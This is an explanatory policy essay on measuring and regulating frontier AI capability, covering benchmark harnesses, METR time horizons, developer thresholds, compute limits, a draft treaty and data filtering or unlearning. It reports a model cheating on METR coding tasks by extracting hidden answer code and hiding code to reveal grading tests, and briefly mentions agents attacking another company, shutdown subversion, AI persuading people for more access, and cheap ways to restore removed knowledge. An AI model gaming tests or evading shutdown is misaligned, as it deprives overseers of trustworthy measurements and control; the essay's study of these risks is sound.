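ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that players get no instructions, so they have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends partly on how many actions a model needs compared with human players. To play, a language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves.

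In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled by how badly GPT-5.6 Sol played the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the result to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised long records, as its own products do. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

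OpenAI obviously preferred the higher score, but ARC Prize later found that the harness had a large effect in its own tests of Astra. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. ARC Prize published the best result from each on the same day: 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting, while its score with the Standard harness ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on the setting.

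If a law had set a limit of 80 per cent, the choice of harness would have decided whether Astra was legal. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep both harnesses, because the Standard harness compares models fairly by giving them all the same interface, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A regulator worried about an ability should use the higher figure, because the model must already have had that ability when it scored 62.7 per cent. But a regulator who wants to know how fast models are improving should compare scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, instead compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness.

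The law would also have to specify what it measures. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its trained network and treat the software around it, the harness, as part of the test conditions. On that view, a rule about a model has to consider the best harness anyone could reasonably build for it, while a rule about a product could be limited to the harness the company sells. Neither figure measures danger. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra's score makes it artificial general intelligence.

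METR measures something closer to practical work. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50 per cent time horizon. This length is the time a person would need, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task much faster.

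Even a fairly ordinary result has a wide margin of error. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes but thought the true figure could be between 1 hour 15 minutes and 5 hours 50 minutes. If a law had required special safeguards above four hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model needed them.

GPT-5.6 Sol was much harder to measure because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark the final one. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

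| How METR treated cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts comes closest to Harding and Sharadin's method, since a model that cheats isn't trying to do the task. But they warn that the evidence gets weaker as testers discard more of it, and here discarding left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

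METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. For a regulator worried about hacking, the cheating may have been the most useful finding, because finding and exploiting bugs in a test takes some of the skill that a cyber rule is meant to control.

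### How developers set thresholds

Developers have had to make decisions despite such uncertainty. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of capability that require stronger safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them, all without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

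On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, then still in development, had reached this level. OpenAI had reached that view the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework also required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* said that it did.

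By then OpenAI had more evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks on known flaws. A perfect score meant the benchmark was too easy to find the model's limit, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. The flaws had all become public between June and August. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page.

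The expert trials are the strongest part of this evidence because the flaws were new, so memory can't explain the results. But they don't settle the question by themselves, since the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the trials OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether success there would carry over to other systems. A court applying the same words as law would have to make the same judgement, probably with an expert on each side.

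OpenAI took precautions 25 days before it was sure, which is what a cautious regulator would want. But a model that reaches the Critical level can still be released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, two days after the declaration, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, chose the tests and made the final decision. A finding of Critical delays a profitable release but is also good publicity for the model, so it isn't obvious whether the company's interests favour such a finding.

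OpenAI knew what kind of attack it was looking for, but it is much less clear what to test for with loss of control, where people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreement among researchers on which capabilities a system would need to cause such an event, what smaller skills make up those capabilities, or at what level any of them becomes dangerous. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether the system would need to be able to copy itself.

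Stix and colleagues found that several companies had set thresholds for related abilities but defined them very differently. Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's was met once people had used a system to speed up AI development substantially beyond its historical rate. A developer could test for Anthropic's threshold before releasing a model, but could confirm Google DeepMind's only after using the model for some time. The thresholds also covered each ability separately, so a system might stay below the limits for both hacking and deception and still be dangerous because it was fairly good at both.

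For now, Stix and colleagues advise governments to focus on what is easier to check, such as where a system operates, what tools it has and what it has permission to do. An AI system that transcribes old military documents doesn't need an email account, however capable it is. They expect this approach to become less reliable if systems learn to persuade people to give them more access.

### Deciding under uncertainty

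A regulator who can't measure an ability exactly can leave a margin by acting on a score well below the dangerous level. The size of the margin should depend on how far better elicitation might raise the score. Two settings nearly tripled Sol's result on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so a regulator worried about a score of 60 on a similar test might start asking questions at 20. METR's intervals also suggest a wide margin. The top of the range was about twice the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and three and a half times the estimate for Sol, even by METR's usual method. These are rough guides, since scores on a hacking test may respond to better elicitation quite differently from scores on a puzzle game. A wide margin suits a threshold better than a ceiling, because a ceiling set that low would outlaw many harmless models.

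The law can also put the burden of proof on the developer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that before a large training run, companies might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power stations already have to make such a case. If tests of the finished model didn't show that it was safe enough, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The company would then bear the consequences of any remaining uncertainty, which seems fair because it knows the most about the model and profits from releasing it.

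Nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability under every possible prompt. If the law required such proof, every developer would fail and the testing rule would become a ban. The law therefore has to specify how much evidence is enough. It might require a team with the tools and skills of a serious criminal group to test the model 3,000 times on each of a list of attacks, with no successes. That result would put the success rate under those conditions below about one in a thousand. A model far below the limit needs less testing. If it can't find the flaws in a beginner's programming exercise, it almost certainly can't break into a hardened browser.

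One round of tests isn't enough, because a model's abilities can grow after release even if its weights don't change. Sol improved at ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI changed the harness, and customers keep building new tools for models. Stix and colleagues recommend that governments review their controls at fixed intervals and whenever the risk changes. The tests also need replacing, since models learn the old questions or, like Astra on ExploitBench, answer all of them. Retesting is most useful while the developer can still withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so it needs a wider safety margin before release.

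A regulator would also need better legal rights than outside testers have now. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol and access to its raw reasoning, which made the evaluation far more informative than one using the public product. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

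## Can capability be limited by limiting computing power and research?

A test can reveal a dangerous ability only once a model has it, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company during such a test. A regulator who wants to act earlier needs something to measure before training finishes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would rather limit models by capability. They propose limiting training compute instead because, they say, nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

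For most language models, training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The developer calculates this before training to know how many chips to buy or rent.

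Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Belfield reports that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2 four years earlier. His case for regulating compute assumes that the most capable models will keep needing the most computing. He says the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

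### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the text of the Act reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, the legal test is capability itself, and officials may assess it with benchmarks and other technical tools. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example could therefore come under the strictest rules even though its training took fewer than 10^25 operations.

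Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may then submit evidence that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the evidence doesn't persuade the Commission, the model is still presumed to pose systemic risk.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, and the law requires it to do so when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it necessary. In February, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for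 one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

The EU amended the Act in July, but National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* says the amendments mainly postponed deadlines and left the core requirements unchanged. On 2 August the Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. It can now demand technical documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still gave the threshold as 10^25.

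### How a fixed number erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If they become g times more efficient each year, an ability that once took 10^25 operations takes 10^25 / g^t operations after t years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
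| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

Published estimates cover this whole range. The lowest comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of how well successive language models predicted text. The research group Epoch AI later estimated a gain of about 6 times a year, using scores on a broad set of benchmarks. An informal analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, gives 16 to 60 times a year for "catch-up", the reduction in the computing needed to match an existing model.

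The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Skill at predicting text reflects improvements in basic training but not most of the later training that teaches a model to reason or use tools. Benchmark scores reflect more of that later training, but developers can also raise them by preparing their models for the tests. A developer catching up to the leader also has the advantage of knowing the goal is achievable, and can copy published methods or train on the leader's answers. The catch-up rate is the most relevant estimate for a rule meant to keep an ability out of circulation, but it would exaggerate how fast the leading models are improving.

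An average rate also doesn't show sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite Ho's estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

Whether a regulator should raise or lower a computing threshold as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve depends on its purpose. A regulator watching the leading companies has to raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, or it will soon be supervising dozens of ordinary models. Belfield describes thresholds that rise over time so that they cover only a few of the largest systems. To keep a particular ability from existing, a regulator has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre would let an international agency lower its limit to compensate for better algorithms. The AI Act defines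 high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which points towards a higher threshold.

### Ability that doesn't come from the training run

A model can also do better if it uses more computing power when it runs, a stage engineers call inference. For example, it can reason for longer or produce many answers so that someone can pick the best. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would normally take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 in a model that does more work during inference. He compares the European threshold with a revoked American one and the emerging British approach, and finds that none attaches any duty to inference.

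The computing power needed to run a model depends on how many people want answers. Each token takes about two operations per parameter. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a thousand attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, take about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, which is less than a millionth of its training compute. A criminal who needs one working attack can easily get that much computing power, and can tell which attempt succeeded. But a company that wanted to run a thousand attempts for each of ten million customers would need 1.4 × 10^25 operations, more than it used to train the model. Limits on chips therefore still restrict widespread use of a model that relies on heavy inference, but do little to stop a single use.

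Ansari examines twenty ways to monitor or restrict inference and finds that fifteen rely on technology that large providers already use commercially, which means only that the components exist. He rates none of the twenty as adequate against a capable state running its own models. Anyone who retrains an open-weight model can also remove its built-in safeguards. Reading customers' questions intrudes on their privacy much more than metering a training run does.

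Developers can also get around limits on computing power through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. This takes much less computing power than developing the same skills from scratch. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by its own larger models, to improve smaller open-weight models. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training this model on them once took about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold.

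The AI Act partly addresses this. One of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start) counts computing used to generate synthetic training data towards a model's total, but doesn't mention the computing used to train the stronger model. Distillation is better at spreading abilities than at creating new ones, however, since the smaller model seldom surpasses the one it learns from. It is therefore a serious problem for a rule about who may have an ability, but less serious for a ceiling that has already stopped anyone from building the stronger model.

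Developers can also divide training among many places. Chips normally exchange updates constantly during training, so developers put them in one building with fast connections. Newer methods let each site train separately for a while before sharing its changes. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using chips on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, far fewer than a frontier model. A law based on the number of operations would cover a larger run of this kind wherever the chips were, but regulators could not detect the run from any single building's electricity use.

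Such problems led the computer scientist Sara Hooker to call compute thresholds shortsighted. According to Ansari, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in 2024 as a first filter. They would use compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny, and tests and risk assessments to decide what precautions each model needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and recommends having a way to change both the threshold's value and what it measures.

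Hooker's objection is strong against relying on compute alone, but it doesn't defeat Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a filter. If the filter misses a dangerous model, a regulator with powers like the Commission's can still designate it. The objection is more serious for a ceiling, where compute alone determines whether a model is allowed.

### Can inspectors find a training run?

Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, doubts that governments could enforce such limits internationally. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he compares AI with nuclear and biological weapons. Nuclear weapons require large plants and rare materials, and satellites, seismic sensors and air samples can reveal a nuclear programme. A biological weapons programme is harder to find, but companies that make DNA can at least check orders for dangerous sequences.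 Koonin thinks inspectors have nothing comparable for AI. From outside, he says, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks the same as forecasting the weather, and a bedroom can serve as a laboratory. He concludes that a government can make developers in its own territory more open but can't hold back AI development worldwide.

Satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling equipment that frontier data centres need. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest one operating, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The chips for these sites come through a narrow supply chain. Belfield notes that each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Scher and colleagues add that two or three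 companies dominate the fast memory these chips need, though they acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues measure computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The table combines their rough judgements of how hard data centres are to find with how long each would take to complete a training run, based on their assumptions about chip speed.

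| H100-equivalents | Could governments find them? | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^25 | Time for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Quite difficult | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Yes, hard to hide | 3 hours | 1 day | 12 days |

Koonin is therefore wrong about training at 10^26 operations and above, where California's rules on frontier models begin. Finishing within a few months would take around 10,000 chips, and governments could probably find them. He is right about 10^24, which a hundred chips in an ordinary building could reach in four months. His own example, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, falls in between. Training it would take a thousand chips about ten weeks, and it is unclear whether anyone would notice.

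Koonin's comparison with weather forecasting is partly valid even for the largest sites, because inspectors who find a building can't tell what its chips are doing without going inside or seeing the operator's records. But nuclear inspectors have to enter buildings too, and a big customer of a cloud company isn't anonymous. At $2 an hour for each chip, renting 10,000 of them for four months would cost almost $60 million. His remark that a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account" applies to much smaller projects.

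Better algorithms will gradually reduce the computing power needed to produce a given ability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^24 in a little over four years. If they become six times as efficient each year, the same reduction will take about two and a half years. A frontier ability that now requires a conspicuous data centre could then be developed on a hundred chips, unless someone stopped the algorithms from improving.

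### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty tries to do this. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while allowing people to keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in almost every other country. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government currently wants such an agreement, and they present the numbers in it as guesses. The main limits on training are:

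- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may give an existing model more than 10^23 operations of further training.
- Any training run above 10^22 operations needs approval and monitoring.

The first limit is a tenth of the level at which the European presumption applies and the Sanders and Casar bill would pause development. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could still run those models, many of which are open-weight and cannot be recalled. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model, and because algorithms will probably improve before any treaty takes effect. They point out that countries have accepted limits below existing levels before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the major naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

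A training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They would see the code and training data and check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, even above the ceiling.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors could watch the declared sites through cameras and power meters, or rerun some of the reported work to check the results. They could also require slow cables between chips.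 With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so a company with slow cables could still serve customers but not train a large new model.

An obvious weakness of the draft is that small groups of chips don't have to be declared. Fifty undeclared groups of 16 chips could together perform 10^24 operations in about two weeks if they were networked with no loss of efficiency. The chips would have cost about $25 million in 2025, which a government or large company could easily afford. The draft forbids networking chips in this way, but someone would have to discover the network to enforce the ban.

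It also provides for inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, but these require the unanimous approval of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. As written, either country could block an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely mainly on its own intelligence services. This is a serious flaw because inspections are most needed when one of the two suspects the other, though the negotiators could correct it.

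One of the draft's assumptions has also become weaker. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not capable enough to advance AI much by doing research themselves, so they could concentrate on training, which is easier to monitor than inference. Leading developers now use models for this work, so a treaty would probably need to monitor inference more closely, which Scher and colleagues warned would be more invasive.

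### From chips to research

Suppose the treaty limited chips but left researchers free to improve algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a ceiling of 10^24 operations would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years to keep the same abilities out of reach. The 16-chip limit would have to shrink to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would then need to track individual chips, and eventually home computers.

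Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also expresses hope that home computers can be left alone, but acknowledges that this may be impossible if algorithms improve enough. A government that wants a lasting limit on AI capability must therefore monitor less and less powerful computers or prevent people from finding more efficient methods.

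The draft takes the second course by restricting research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to train models outside monitored sites. A technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue if it didn't advance general abilities. The restrictions could extend beyond today's methods, because an entirely different approach to AI might need far less computing.

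Chip limits can't enforce these research rules, so inspectors would have to monitor researchers as well as machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those innovations using fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, half the size of a cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored.

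Still, a researcher with eight chips can learn only so much, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable innovations bring their full benefit only at large scale. Inspectors could check the code for every big training run at a declared site and reject new methods. A secret group could still invent a method, but it would be harder for them to test it properly or use it to build a powerful model.

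Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce research limits. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be best for finding secret projects, and automatic code review would be best for companies that have declared themselves. Other options include resident auditors, monitoring software on researchers' computers, official review of papers before publication, and lie detectors, which have a poor scientific record.

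Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this estimate speculative. If progress fell in proportion, then at 10 per cent of previous effort a threefold annual gain would shrink to about 12 per cent, and a hundredfold improvement would take 42 years instead of four. But a secret group might replace some of the missing researchers with AI systems. Scher thinks unknown data centres would be the hardest problem, because a group with sufficiently capable AI would need only chips.

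*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that research limits may not be necessary. If the world doesn't yet have enough chips to build dangerous AI, halting chip production might delay it by decades. This would avoid restricting research but deny new chips to hospitals, scientists and businesses that wanted them for harmless work. It would fail if existing chips turned out to be enough, perhaps because of better algorithms.

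### The cost to inquiry and speech

Under the draft, people could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, but it would be hard for them to know in advance what was prohibited. When Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, they tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. Reviewers applying the draft's rules might have approved it as research on a particular application. Reviewers cautious enough to stop it would probably have stopped much ordinary translation work too. Scher acknowledges that it is difficult to predict where research will lead.

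American law offers an uncertain precedent for keeping research secret. Since 1946, US law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether this kind of secrecy violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

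Later lawsuits over encryption offer a closer parallel to AI. The United States long restricted the export of encryption software as if it were a weapon. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government can still restrict protected speech for a strong enough reason. But it would probably struggle to defend a ban on publishing every method that makes training more efficient, since most of these methods have harmless uses and individually contribute little to superintelligence.

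Scher warns that governments could also use the measures for political repression or surveillance, or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of tyranny, because superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is a real prospect in the coming years. A researcher who doubts that would see the measures as a definite loss of freedom to guard against a danger that may never arise.

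Scientists have sometimes accepted limits on their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments with modified DNA, including the cloning of genes from highly dangerous microbes. These limits were easier to accept because they covered only particular experiments. An AI rule could be similarly narrow if it prohibited only methods for training large models at hidden sites. A ban on making general-purpose AI more efficient would restrict much more research, because researchers pursue efficiency for ordinary reasons, such as saving money and electricity.

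## Can a dangerous capability be removed from a model or withheld from users?

Limits on chips and research are meant to stop dangerous models from being built. A government could instead let developers build capable models but require the developers to remove the dangerous abilities. In their early summary of the American superintelligence bill, Sanders and Casar assign a new federal agency to supervise such removals. Their two examples of abilities to remove are subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks.

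Suppose a company doesn't want its model to help anyone make a virus more infectious. It can filter the relevant papers out of the training data, or it can train the model on everything and then try to remove the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Both methods target the capability itself. The company can also train the model to refuse questions on the subject, or sell the model only to laboratories it has checked, but these methods leave the knowledge in the model.

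### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a second program checked the documents flagged in the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. This check added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

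O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Guessing among four options should score 25 per cent, but always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The models' scores in unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

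O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. But that is only about 1/1,800 of the amount of text used in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for computing, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, but they don't know how good the text would have to be.

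According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), someone who already had suitable text could reverse this filtering for less than $100. Maiwald's team, which included staff of the AI Security Institute, ran a similar experiment on models that learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They left viral proteins out of the training data and trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

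Larger models are usually better at predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. With filtering, the gain from greater size was only 36 per cent of normal for viral proteins, but 99 per cent for other proteins. The filter was therefore quite precise, but Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all the lost performance in the largest model with less than $80 worth of computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models, although the team trained only one model of each kind. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so in this field an attacker wouldn't have to pay to create it.

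Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering training data changes with scale. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge instead. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding individual words and phrases, since a few words in an otherwise irrelevant document can matter. GPT-2, for example, learned basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted French.

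Rathi and Radford found that hiding words from a model during training worked much better than dropping whole documents. An unfiltered model could match the largest word-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Models trained by either method scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

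A filter can still remove a lot of useful material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Training on the others might have made the model more useful to a vaccine researcher. Governments could use the same methods for censorship. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that a simple keyword filter can remove a historical event from a model's knowledge, and that more advanced filters can remove whole viewpoints.

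### Making a trained model forget

Developers have to filter data before training, but an agency would usually discover a dangerous ability by testing a finished model. The agency could order the developer to start again with filtered data, which would mean paying for the whole training run twice, or it could accept unlearning on the existing model.

In a typical unlearning method, the developer prepares one set of text for the model to forget and another for it to keep, then adjusts the parameters until the model does badly on the first set and about as well as before on the second. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) sorts twelve methods into three families. The first pushes the model away from its old answers, the second disrupts its internal representation of the subject to be forgotten, and the third teaches the model to reject questions about that subject.

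A model can stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger recovered 88 per cent of a model's original accuracy on facts that unlearning had supposedly removed, without teaching it those facts again. The model must therefore have kept most of them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) notes that researchers have restored unlearned knowledge with a small amount of data. Safeguards can also be undone unintentionally. O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary further training on an unrelated subject quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The same training didn't restore knowledge they had filtered out of the training data.

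Shilov and colleagues compared unlearning with data filtering by using each to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to return to its normal level after a leading unlearning method, and 85 to 92 million after filtering. Because the model was so small, the roughly sevenfold difference is more informative than the exact numbers.

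Another method falls between filtering and unlearning. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the model for a dangerous subject, such as biology. Only the reserved part learns from text labelled as biology. The developer switches that part off when the model trains on other text, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part. The removal lasted as long as with the strictest filtering, and the method handled mislabelled text better, but it slowed training on general knowledge by 6 per cent.

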